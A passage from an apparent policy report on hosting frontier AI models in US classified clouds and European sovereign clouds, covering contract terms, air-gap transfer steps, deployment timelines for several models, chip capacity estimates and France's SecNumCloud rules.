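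Training a model under JWCC is harder. A Pentagon office could order computing in a classified region and let the developer's cleared staff use it as mission partners, but the work would have to serve a defense mission and the office would have to pay for it. The office could probably justify training a model for military use, but it would have more trouble justifying a developer's next commercial model unless the government had decided that protecting that model was itself a defense mission. Serving models to the public is plainly outside JWCC's scope.

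Renting space directly from the cloud company would still involve the government. Under the WHS contract, a cloud company must get approval from the responsible authority before anyone outside JWCC can use its classified JWCC infrastructure. Contractors who rent Amazon's Secret-level computing also need a sponsor.

Even with a sponsor, some of JWCC's terms might worry the owner of valuable weights:

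- The cloud company must keep unrestricted physical access to its infrastructure. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so a developer might be handing its weights to a competitor.
- The Pentagon can order changes to the infrastructure, and the cloud company must start making them within eight hours.
- Software licenses can't allow a supplier to audit the Pentagon's systems. If the supplier thinks the Pentagon has broken the license, it must allow 90 days for a correction before it can cut off the service.

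The license rules are written for the cloud companies, but the work statement requires third-party licenses to comply with JWCC's terms, so the rules would probably bind an AI developer too. A developer used to monitoring its customers and suspending them for misuse would give up a lot of control.

The contract also has some advantages for the developer. The Pentagon can send teams certified by the National Security Agency to attack the cloud as a hostile state would, including from an insider's position, and few private customers could arrange such a test.

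*DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports that UCM Core will serve customers across the federal government. Sponsors may therefore become easier to find. A civilian agency with an interest in AI security might be able to order the computing itself, though it would still need the money, a purpose within its legal powers, and a cloud company with enough free chips.

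## How AI models have been brought into classified regions

Microsoft spent 18 months getting its first OpenAI model into a classified cloud. In January 2026, it offered a newer one there 35 days after the model's commercial release. These dates are the most direct evidence of how quickly a frontier model can reach a classified network, but they all concern running a finished model for officials, which is the easiest hosting task.

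### GPT-4 and the first approvals

On May 2, 2024, Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft said it was the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The work must have begun around November 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on March 14, 2023. William Chappell, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, said his team wasn't sure at first how to do it.

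Part of the work was overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Manson doesn't say how much of the 18 months this took, but starting with a machine that already had power and cooling must have saved a lot of time. Secure space alone can take 12 to 24 months to plan, build and accredit.

About 10,000 people could in theory use the model. It was static, meaning it could read the files they gave it but didn't learn from them. Chappell said this was meant to keep the model from learning one user's secrets and revealing them to another.

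The model was running, but the intelligence community still had to accredit it. FedScoop describes the deployment as one for testing, without approval for wider use. Microsoft announced that approval about eight and a half months later, on January 16, 2025, when it said that its Azure OpenAI service and 25 other products were authorized under ICD 503 for Top Secret work. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) gives GPT-4o as an example of the models on offer. DISA's approval for Secret work followed in early February.

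Microsoft took a little over two years to go from starting the project to having an authorized service. Engineering took up most of that time, and approval took the last third.

### How the files get in

Companies say little about how they move a model across an air gap. The steps below follow general practice for isolated networks, and the details will differ between regions.

1. **Packaging.** The developer exports the weights along with the serving software, which loads them and turns users' requests into answers. Software on an ordinary server often downloads missing parts from the internet, so this package has to include every library and driver. Engineers also have to remove or replace anything that contacts the developer's own servers, such as a license check.
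2. **Transfer.** Staff bring the package in on approved drives or send it through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours over a fairly slow link of one gigabit per second.
3. **Checks.** Staff compute a short code, called a hash, from the files and compare it with the developer's. If anyone has changed the files, the codes won't match. Staff also scan for malicious code, since some formats for storing weights can contain programs that run when the file opens. Neither check can find hidden behavior that the model learned in training.
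4. **Hardware fit.** The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips available. An Nvidia H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them holds about 1.1 terabytes. A two-terabyte model would need at least two such servers, with extra memory for users' requests. Engineers can shrink the model by storing its numbers less precisely, but then they have to check that its answers haven't become worse.
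5. **Testing.** Engineers can put the same questions to the commercial and classified copies and compare the answers. Security staff check access rights and logs, and that one user's data doesn't reach another.
6. **Updates.** Every correction and new version has to go through the same steps. The developer can't fix a fault remotely, and error reports may contain secrets, so operators can't simply send them out.

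The transfer should take hours or days. Getting hardware and approval can take months, but a region that already has both can repeat the other steps fairly quickly.

Arrangements also differ in whether the developer helps monitor how people use the model, which can require regular updates. In Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, OpenAI cannot see users' questions or the model's answers. Under its own February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, however, OpenAI runs its safety software on a cloud-only deployment and updates the classifiers, which are programs meant to detect forbidden uses. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to bring in each update and get any necessary approval for it. A developer that wants to keep control of these safeguards should therefore plan a regular way to bring updates into the region, as well as the first delivery.

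### From 14 months to five weeks

Microsoft's model catalog entry *gpt-5.2* lists a version date of December 11, 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft announced that the model was available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds (Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026)). The table compares GPT-5.2 with the two earlier OpenAI models that have usable dates.

| Model | Public release | First public date in a classified region | Gap |
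|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 2, 2024 (Top Secret, for testing) | 415 days |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 (Top Secret, authorized) | 248 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 (Secret and Top Secret) | 35 days |

The improvement is even larger if we count only authorized use. The first authorized service came 674 days after GPT-4's release, when OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4 with newer models. GPT-4o was authorized 248 days after its release, but it may have been running in the classified cloud for some time before then, so those 248 days could include a long wait for approval.

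The existing authorization probably explains most of the drop. Officials had spent months reviewing Azure OpenAI as a new service, but GPT-5.2 was a new model inside that approved service and could inherit most of its security controls.

On December 4, 2025, a week before GPT-5.2's release, Microsoft announced that it had put H200 chips in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to the list of posts on its *Azure Government* blog. Microsoft didn't say that GPT-5.2 runs on them, but it no longer had to rebuild a supercomputer, as it had for GPT-4. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, so a classified region may not need the latest chips to run a new model.

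Microsoft says that government users' requests for faster access influenced an "accelerated release timeline". This suggests that five weeks is closer to Microsoft's hurried pace than to its normal one.

The work on GPT-5.2 may also have taken longer than 35 days. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in its commercial cloud and offered this one there when it came out, so its engineers must have had the weights before the public release and could have started preparing the classified version then. A developer without such a close partner would first have to agree with a cloud company on who may hold its weights, and then teach that company's engineers to run the model.

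Public announcements of later models don't continue the trend. On September 9, 2026, Microsoft announced three GPT-5.6 models for Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government data (Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026)). The announcement doesn't mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds, and Microsoft had not announced another model for them on its government blog since GPT-5.2. If none had arrived, users there still had GPT-5.2, which was five weeks old in January and nine months old by September.

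Some classified users did get newer models by then, perhaps through another cloud or without an announcement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September that military users had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT and liked them (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Claude, Grok and Gemini

The dates for other developers' models are less exact. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, in late 2024. Palantir, a defense software company, hosted Anthropic's Claude inside secure military networks. Anthropic released several versions of Claude in 2024, so we can't calculate the gap between a model's release and its classified use from this date.

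Scientific American also reports that, until early 2026, the public knew of no other large language model running on those networks. This appears to conflict with Microsoft's announcements, since DISA had authorized Azure OpenAI for Secret data in February 2025. The Pentagon may have been able to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud but built Claude into the software its staff relied on. Michael said in March 2026 that the department had "one primary provider". An authorization can therefore go mostly unused for a year, so its date isn't a good guide to when officials start depending on a model.

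The first public date for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, is that of its agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on February 23 and added that it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude or how long that would take. By September 10, Michael was saying that users of Maven, the military's Palantir-built intelligence software, found Grok faster than the alternatives. Grok therefore went from agreement to real use in at most six and a half months, and possibly much less.

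Google's Gemini took longer to get permission. On March 7, Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still trying to get Google's AI into classified settings. Ten days later, Michael said Gemini would be the next model his department deployed. At the start of May, Google was among the companies with an agreement for classified networks, but the reports don't give a date for Gemini's first use there.

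OpenAI's direct agreement with the Pentagon seems to have led to the fastest deployment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the agreement late on Friday, February 27. On March 17, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* quoted Michael as saying that the department had deployed OpenAI "in the last few weeks", which would mean deployment came at most 18 days after the announcement.

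But Michael didn't say which network he meant, and he went on to talk about models moving "up-echelon into different classification networks", so the March deployment may have been on a less protected system. OpenAI had also already signed a prototype contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as had Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Counting from the July contract, OpenAI took about eight months to reach the March deployment.

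### Replacing Claude in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon began removing Claude from all its classified systems, an unplanned test of how fast such systems can change models. The department and Anthropic had disagreed over limits on military use of Claude; a district judge ruled for the company in one case in August, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

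In February, one official conceded that it would be difficult to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). President Trump nevertheless set a six-month deadline. The days in this table are counted from March 5, when the Pentagon said it had formally told Anthropic that its products were a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026).

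| Date in 2026 | Days | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | 0 | Formal notice to Anthropic |
| March 17 | 12 | Michael says OpenAI's models are deployed somewhere in the department |
| Early May | About 57 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
| June 8 | 95 | Press report that testing of replacements is still under way |
| September 10 | 189 | Michael says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
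| September 30 | 209 | Michael's target for finishing |

The May agreements covered Secret networks and those at "Impact Level 7", a semi-official label for networks above Secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, and Oracle joined the same day. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the companies' AI was approved for these networks, but that some companies were still finalizing their contracts when the agreements were announced.

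A month later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Tech Times is a minor outlet, but its report fits what the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told an interviewer in March. He said that development of the replacement models had begun and that he expected them to be ready very soon, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

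The 90 percent figure comes only from Michael, who ran the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the change as a success. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or contracts. He said that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". If that is right, the most important system changed models within roughly four months of the notice. The remaining tenth missed the six-month deadline, though perhaps only by a few weeks.

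Installing models took little of this time. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine reports that the swap itself takes minutes. That can only be true once the new model is on the network and officials have approved it. The surrounding work is slower because staff have to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, get the replacement through security reviews, and learn which mistakes it tends to make. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

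Kahn also said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent on the classified networks. It sat on top of existing software and couldn't trigger actions such as firing a weapon, which probably made it easier to remove. An agency that lets a model run long tasks across many of its systems would have more to reconnect and retest, so the next change of vendors could take longer than seven months even if approvals get faster.

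A developer that wants a new, protected copy of its model would probably need less than seven months, since no older model would have to be removed first. But the replacement companies had contracts and working prototypes before March, and at least OpenAI's models were already authorized in Microsoft's regions. A developer without any of these would have needed longer.

Adding models to the Pentagon's unclassified system was no quicker. GenAI.mil, a website where more than three million staff and contractors can use commercial models, opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. OpenAI planned to add ChatGPT in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on August 31, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT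 today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the launch to "months of security testing".

ChatGPT reached the unclassified site about two months late, apparently after Maven had already switched to other models. The number of users and the political pressure to replace Claude quickly may each partly explain this. A lower classification level doesn't guarantee a faster launch.

A launch date is also a poor guide to what users can do. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let them build agents or connect the model to their email. The official was describing the unclassified site, but such limits would be at least as common on closed networks, where every connection to another system needs its own approval.

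### Where the other copies run

In each of these cases, the classified region received a copy of a commercial model or a version tuned for government. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.2 to the public, and Anthropic kept developing Claude in its own commercial facilities while Palantir ran it for the military. Nobody had to shut down a commercial service or move a research team. The 35 days for GPT-5.2 are therefore the time it took to add a copy, not the time it would take to protect every copy of a model. The difference matters because a thief can target the least protected copy.

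There is also no evidence here about serving the public from a classified region, since these networks admit only approved users.

The cases offer a little evidence about training. Azure Machine Learning was among the products authorized for Top Secret work in January 2025. Microsoft says customers there can use it to train and manage open-source models, and to bring in or build their own large language models. Officials have therefore accepted training software inside an air-gapped cloud. But an agency adapting an open-source model to its own documents needs far fewer chips and researchers than a company developing a frontier model, and none of the announced deployments involved moving frontier model development into such a cloud.

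## How much AI computing the classified regions hold

Microsoft could add GPT-5.2 to its classified clouds within five weeks only because it had suitable chips there. Cloud companies name some of the AI chips they offer in classified regions but don't publish how many they have installed. We can still estimate how many chips each hosting task needs and compare this with what is public.

### What each task needs

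A model with two trillion weights, each stored in one byte (8 bits), occupies two terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips has 2.1 terabytes of memory on those chips, according to AWS (2026), so the model fits but leaves almost no room for users' requests. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72 of these chips and has about 19 terabytes of on-chip memory, and the model fills roughly a ninth of that.

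The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- The rack's advertised peak is 1,440 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, according to Wccftech. (One petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) With 8-bit numbers it manages half of that, and it achieves 5 percent of the 8-bit peak when answering requests.
- The model needs two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, or four trillion in all. One rack can therefore handle 9,000 tokens per second.
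- Officials do all their work in the same eight hours. A second full set of racks stands ready at another site, since JWCC requires at least two data centers at each level.
- Members of the public use the model evenly around the clock, and their service has no backup.
- A rack needs 166 kilowatts. This comes from a Texas campus where the data center company Nscale is to supply Microsoft with nearly 104,000 GB300 chips and 240 megawatts of power, according to Verdict.

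| Task | Tokens per person per day | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 officials, light use | 100,000 | 8 | 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 officials, heavy use with agents | 1 million | 78 | 13 MW |
| 100 million members of the public | 10,000 | About 1,300 | About 210 MW |
| The Texas campus, for comparison | – | About 1,400 | 240 MW |

Light use comes to a billion tokens a day. That is close to the 894 million tokens a day that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said agentic workflows used during the Iran war, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

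The hardware assumptions are conservative, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token and would need fewer racks. The usage assumptions are less safe, since an agent that works all day could use far more than a million tokens.

The computing needed for training is harder to estimate. A site like the Texas campus could train a frontier model, whether or not Microsoft uses it for that, but a single training run can need much less capacity. Training a frontier model in 2026 could plausibly take 10^26 operations. If each rack sustains a sixth of its peak 8-bit speed, the Texas cluster would finish that run in about a week. The 78 racks for heavy official use would take about four months if they did nothing else.

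But developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs, tests and generating training data, and they usually work on several models at once. So while a government might fit one final training run into a fairly modest classified hall, moving the whole research program inside would take a site closer in size to the Texas campus.

### Chips in the classified regions today

The table shows the most powerful AI chips publicly documented in three companies' classified clouds. The third column gives the number of eight-chip servers needed just to hold the two-terabyte model.

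| Cloud | Chip | Servers to hold the model | Number installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Secret | Nvidia H100 (August 2024) | 4 | Not public |
| Amazon Top Secret | Not named | – | Not public |
| Microsoft Secret and Top Secret | Nvidia H200 (December 2025) | 2 | Not public |
| Oracle, all classification levels | Not named | – | Not public |

Amazon has also added a smaller Nvidia chip, the L4, to its Secret Region (AWS (2025)). An L4 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so it suits small models and image analysis rather than frontier models. AWS doesn't name any AI chips in its description of its Top Secret cloud. Oracle's *3 imperatives for building the digital shield* advertises "high performance GPU clusters" but doesn't give their size.

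Microsoft said it was adding more chips and that its H200 deployments could scale to thousands, but that figure describes the design rather than the number installed. If an H200 does 40 percent as much work as a Blackwell Ultra chip, 10,000 officials would need about 1,440 H200s for light use, including the backup. Microsoft may well have that many, but it is less likely to have the roughly 14,000 needed for heavy use.

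Amazon's commercial customers have had access to GB300 racks since December 2, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). In August 2026, Amazon began offering Blackwell Ultra servers in Hyderabad and São Paulo, but its public lists still included none in its classified regions.

### The intelligence agencies' shortage

The best evidence that classified regions are short of modern chips comes from current and former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a May New York Times report. They said the CIA, the NSA and other agencies couldn't properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions require Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The chip shortage may be why Microsoft had announced no OpenAI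 model after GPT-5.2 for its classified clouds.

A model can depend on newer hardware even when older chips have enough total memory to hold it. When engineers split a model across many chips, the chips exchange data for every token. An H200 server links eight chips at high speed, but traffic between servers is much slower. A Grace Blackwell rack links all 72 of its chips at high speed, so a model designed for such racks may run too slowly on older hardware.

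Anthropic's Mythos model runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation. To work around the shortage, the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using Mythos even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A developer that might need to move its model into a classified region at short notice should therefore keep a version that runs acceptably on older chips.

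The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, according to the same report. Microsoft's H200s may be of limited help to an agency whose data and software are on Amazon's cloud.

### Money and construction plans

The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for the intelligence agencies, partly to pay for buildings that can support Grace Blackwell chips. As of May 2026, Congress still had to approve the request. The administration was also moving $800 million from other budgets to get computing capacity sooner.

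Amazon's expansion plan gives a rough idea of what this money could buy. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $800 million would buy about 21 megawatts, more than the 13 megawatts for heavy official use. The full $9 billion would buy about 230 megawatts, nearly as much as the Texas campus has. These estimates are probably too high, since the agencies may spend some of the money on other things.

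Amazon's own plan is much larger, but it covers the unclassified GovCloud as well as the Secret and Top Secret regions, and Amazon hasn't published how much each will get. If the classified regions got 5 percent, they would have 65 megawatts, five times what heavy official use would require. A quarter would be 325 megawatts, more than the Texas campus's initial capacity. Even then, Amazon would probably divide the chips between two classification levels and several sites, so each site might be too small for a developer's research.

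Amazon said it would break ground in 2026 but gave no locations or detailed construction schedule (MeriTalk). At the company's Washington summit on June 30, 2026, an AWS executive still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a "goal" (Washington Technology). Amazon mentioned the expansion in its summary of the summit but reported no construction. Secure space takes 12 to 24 months or more to build, so halls begun in late 2026 are unlikely to open before late 2027.

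CoreWeave, a company that rents AI chips to many leading AI developers, wants to enter the same market. On July 30, 2026, it announced a plan with the defense contractor Leidos to offer its cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. CoreWeave (2026) says the service would support training and running models. Leidos would help with accreditation and connect the cloud to the agencies' work. The plan could appeal to AI developers that already use CoreWeave, because their software might need fewer changes.

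CoreWeave has not announced any sites, sizes or opening dates, and the amount of classified computing depends on what agencies need and what Congress funds. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), the two companies had not signed definitive agreements when they announced the plan. CoreWeave had more than one gigawatt of active power and contracts for over 3.5 gigawatts, but The Next Web expects the classified portion to be "tiny by comparison".

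### Nuclear weapons work and the national laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is further along. On June 30, 2026, it announced a cloud with Amazon for Secret information and Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. NNSA (2026) says this is the first cloud with an enterprise-wide authorization for such data. The cloud connects the agency's laboratories and factories and will run its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI for science.

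The project shows that officials will trust a commercial cloud with nuclear secrets. But NNSA hasn't said how many AI chips the cloud has, so the project doesn't establish that the cloud could run a frontier model for thousands of people.

The Energy Department's laboratories also have their own supercomputers. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one called Venado for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. These machines give the government another place to run a finished model, with staff who already know how to protect secrets. But the laboratories also use them for scientific work, and a developer that took over a supercomputer would displace that work.

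A computer system can be on a laboratory's grounds without being on a classified network. CSIS points out that much AI work, such as preparing data and training models, often happens on less restricted systems. It warns that hackers who target a company's AI on those systems could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons. A commercial data center on Energy Department land might benefit from the site's guards, but it would still need all the usual approvals before it could hold classified information.

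### Why capacity can't grow quickly

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a chip shortage, while The Next Web says the constraint on classified AI clouds "is not chips" but clearance. Both are partly right. Chips are scarce everywhere, and The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that a shortage of memory chips is also holding back classified AI projects. But Microsoft deployed hundreds of thousands of Grace Blackwell chips commercially in less than a year, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft First to Power On NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs* (2026). Heavy use by 10,000 officials would take about 5,600 chips, and the government could probably get that many if it made this a priority. It would have more trouble finding accredited halls with the power and liquid cooling to run them, partly because the agencies didn't set aside enough money for such halls in earlier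 years.

Grid power matters much more for training than for serving officials. A large data center site may have 13 megawatts available, but 240 megawatts usually requires a major project with the local utility. Commercial customers are competing for the same power. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft doesn't have enough powered data center space to meet demand, and that more chips alone won't solve the problem.

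Military bases have land and guards, but building there may also be slow. The House defense spending bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

The obvious shortcut would be to take over a commercial AI cluster that already exists. The government could try this in a few ways:

- **Convert the whole building.** The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that companies can't quickly upgrade commercial data centers for classified work, and adding shielding to a finished building is especially slow.
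- **Move the racks.** Trucks could carry 78 racks to an accredited hall in days, but the hall would need enough power and the right cooling. Security staff would also have to inspect equipment that uncleared people had handled, and might reject it.
- **Prepare a commercial hall in advance.** A company could build to the SCIF standard, do ordinary commercial work there and switch to classified work in an emergency. This looks like the most promising option, but the company would have to control access from the first day and find somewhere else for its commercial customers when the switch came.

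### Which tasks the capacity could support

Existing classified regions can probably run a finished frontier model for several thousand officials if the model works on H100 or H200 chips. But many of those chips are already in use. Stanley called computing a "bottleneck" in May 2026 and said the Pentagon was looking for more at every classification level. A developer that moved into these regions in an emergency might have to wait for a new delivery unless officials took chips from other users.

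Thousands of officials using AI agents all day would probably require new data halls. The $800 million could pay for enough computing if the agencies spent much of it on modern racks and had somewhere to put them.

Current classified regions are very unlikely to have enough computing capacity for a developer's whole research program. Amazon's expansion could change that if a large share went to one classified site, but Amazon has not publicly committed to this. The same capacity could in principle serve 100 million members of the public, but not from behind an air gap.

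A developer that only wants to store a spare copy of its weights securely needs hardly any capacity, because two terabytes of weights fit on a single drive.

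## Sovereign clouds in Europe, Australia and NATO

In a US classified region, the cloud company, its staff and its customers all answer to the US government. Other governments that want a modern cloud usually buy American technology too, so they have to consider what the supplier and the US government could do to them. Sovereign clouds are meant to reduce this risk, but sellers use the word "sovereign" for arrangements that solve different problems.

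### Four meanings of sovereignty

A buyer who asks for sovereignty may be asking any of these questions:

1. Where do the data and the backups lie?
2. Whose law applies? In other words, which courts and agencies can order the provider to hand over data or stop the service?
3. Who operates the system, and from where?
4. Would it keep running if the foreign parent company cut it off?

A cloud can do well on one measure of sovereignty and badly on another. The analyst Amit Eyal Govrin, quoted in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026), gives the example of a German company that uses Amazon's ordinary Frankfurt region. Its data is in Germany, but if the region fails, the alert may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. In October 2026 Microsoft added AI to the version of its cloud that customers run on their own premises. In *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans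 Azure en local*, Ducellier (2026) thought that this would help customers keep working through a disruption but that it left their exposure to US law unresolved.

Sellers tend to define sovereignty in ways that suit them. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article, an AWS technologist divides it into two parts: where data resides and which operators can reach it, and whether the system is independent and survives disruption. Neither part covers whose law applies, which is the hardest question for an American company to answer. France's official definition does. When Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral advertised a "sovereign" AI service in July 2026, Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, pointed out that it didn't meet that definition, even though it could run disconnected.

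Meeting sovereignty rules doesn't by itself make a cloud resistant to theft by a state. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need a court order to steal a model, and it can exploit a software flaw whatever the operators' nationality. Sovereignty rules often come with ordinary security measures, which do help. But in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the French government said its rules help against threats "of cybercriminal origin". Those attackers correspond to RAND's SL3, two levels below SL5, which covers top-priority state operations.

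### Amazon's separate European region

Amazon announced its European Sovereign Cloud in October 2023, according to Windows Report's *Amazon Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud to Address User Concerns*. In June 2025, it was still promising to open by the end of that year (Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*). The first region opened in the German state of Brandenburg on January 15, 2026, about two weeks late and 27 months after the announcement.

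Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* (2026) describes a cloud region that is physically and logically separate from Amazon's others and operated only by EU residents. It has its own billing and login systems, so records of user permissions can also stay in the EU. It opened with more than 90 services, and Amazon plans to spend more than €7.8 billion on it in Germany.

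Amazon also set up a German parent company with three subsidiaries, all led by EU citizens. One subsidiary holds the digital certificates that prove to a customer's computer that it has reached the real service, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a dispute, whoever controls the certificates could disrupt the service without access to its servers.

Amazon says the region could run indefinitely without contact with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, its European staff could use a copy of the source code to maintain the services. This is a serious attempt to answer the fourth question, though "indefinitely" is probably optimistic because engineers who can fix faults in the code would still need replacement chips.

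The region is not air-gapped, and AWS customers anywhere in the world can use it. It is therefore much more like GovCloud, Amazon's separate region for unclassified US government data, than like a classified region. An operator has to live in the EU, but doesn't need the equivalent of a Top Secret clearance.

### French and German operators of American technology

France wanted more than a separate region. ANSSI, its cybersecurity agency, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its rules. The current version, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), covers all four meanings of sovereignty:

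- The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there. Customer support may come from outside the EU if the provider controls and supervises it from inside.
- The provider must have its head office in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24 percent of its capital or votes, and together they may hold no more than 39 percent. They can't have a veto or appoint most of the board.
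- A non-EU supplier must have no technical means of obtaining the data.
- The provider must be able to keep the service going with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. The alternative is for the supplier to be SecNumCloud-qualified itself.

Amazon's Brandenburg region would fail the ownership rule, since Amazon owns it.

The rules also require many conventional security measures, including separated networks, intrusion sensors and a yearly audit by approved testers. The testers must try to break into management interfaces "exposed on a public network", so ANSSI expects qualified clouds to be connected to the internet. France has separate rules for classified defense secrets.

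In August 2026 the French prime minister made SecNumCloud compulsory for private clouds that hold the state's most sensitive data (Boero, 2026, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données*). American companies can still take part by licensing their technology to a French operator.

S3NS, which the defense company Thales controls, does this with Google's cloud. Google supplies the software, and nearly 200 S3NS employees run it in French data centers. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS diverts each Google update to a "quarantine" system that contains no customer data. Automated tools take each program apart, check it against security criteria and compare its behavior with the previous version's before S3NS decides whether to install it. About five million components go through this process every year. S3NS can also read Google's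 source code to help with its audits.

This part of the French approach would also protect against theft, because a state could hide spying software in a supplier's update. It would work for the software around an AI model, but not for hidden behavior in the weights of a new version.

ANSSI granted S3NS's PREMI3NS service a three-year SecNumCloud qualification on December 17, 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) attests that the service offers protection from non-European law. Thales created S3NS in 2022, and its *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* says it kept a promise to qualify within three years. That can only be right if the company was created in the last two weeks of 2022. About thirty customers could test the service before it was qualified.

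It is less certain that S3NS could do without Google for long. Abilian, a French software company, concludes in an unofficial assessment that S3NS could run temporarily on its licensed copy of Google's technology while it looked for alternatives, but that its dependence on that technology rules out full autonomy.

Bleu does the same job for Microsoft's cloud and office software. Capgemini and Orange created it in January 2024 and each own half, according to Orange Business. It opened for general use in October 2026 with several dozen services (Clapaud (2026), in *Le cloud Bleu est là*), but without its SecNumCloud qualification. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* had reported that approval was expected in the first half of 2026. By October it was expected at the end of the year, according to FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le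 cloud Bleu* (2026), a sponsored article by a company that moves customers' data to Bleu. The first customers had begun moving to Bleu before it was qualified.

Qualification can also be slow for providers that don't run a copy of a huge American cloud. Free Pro, a French telecoms company, announced on December 1, 2026 that its private cloud had qualified. The process took more than two years, according to *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026).

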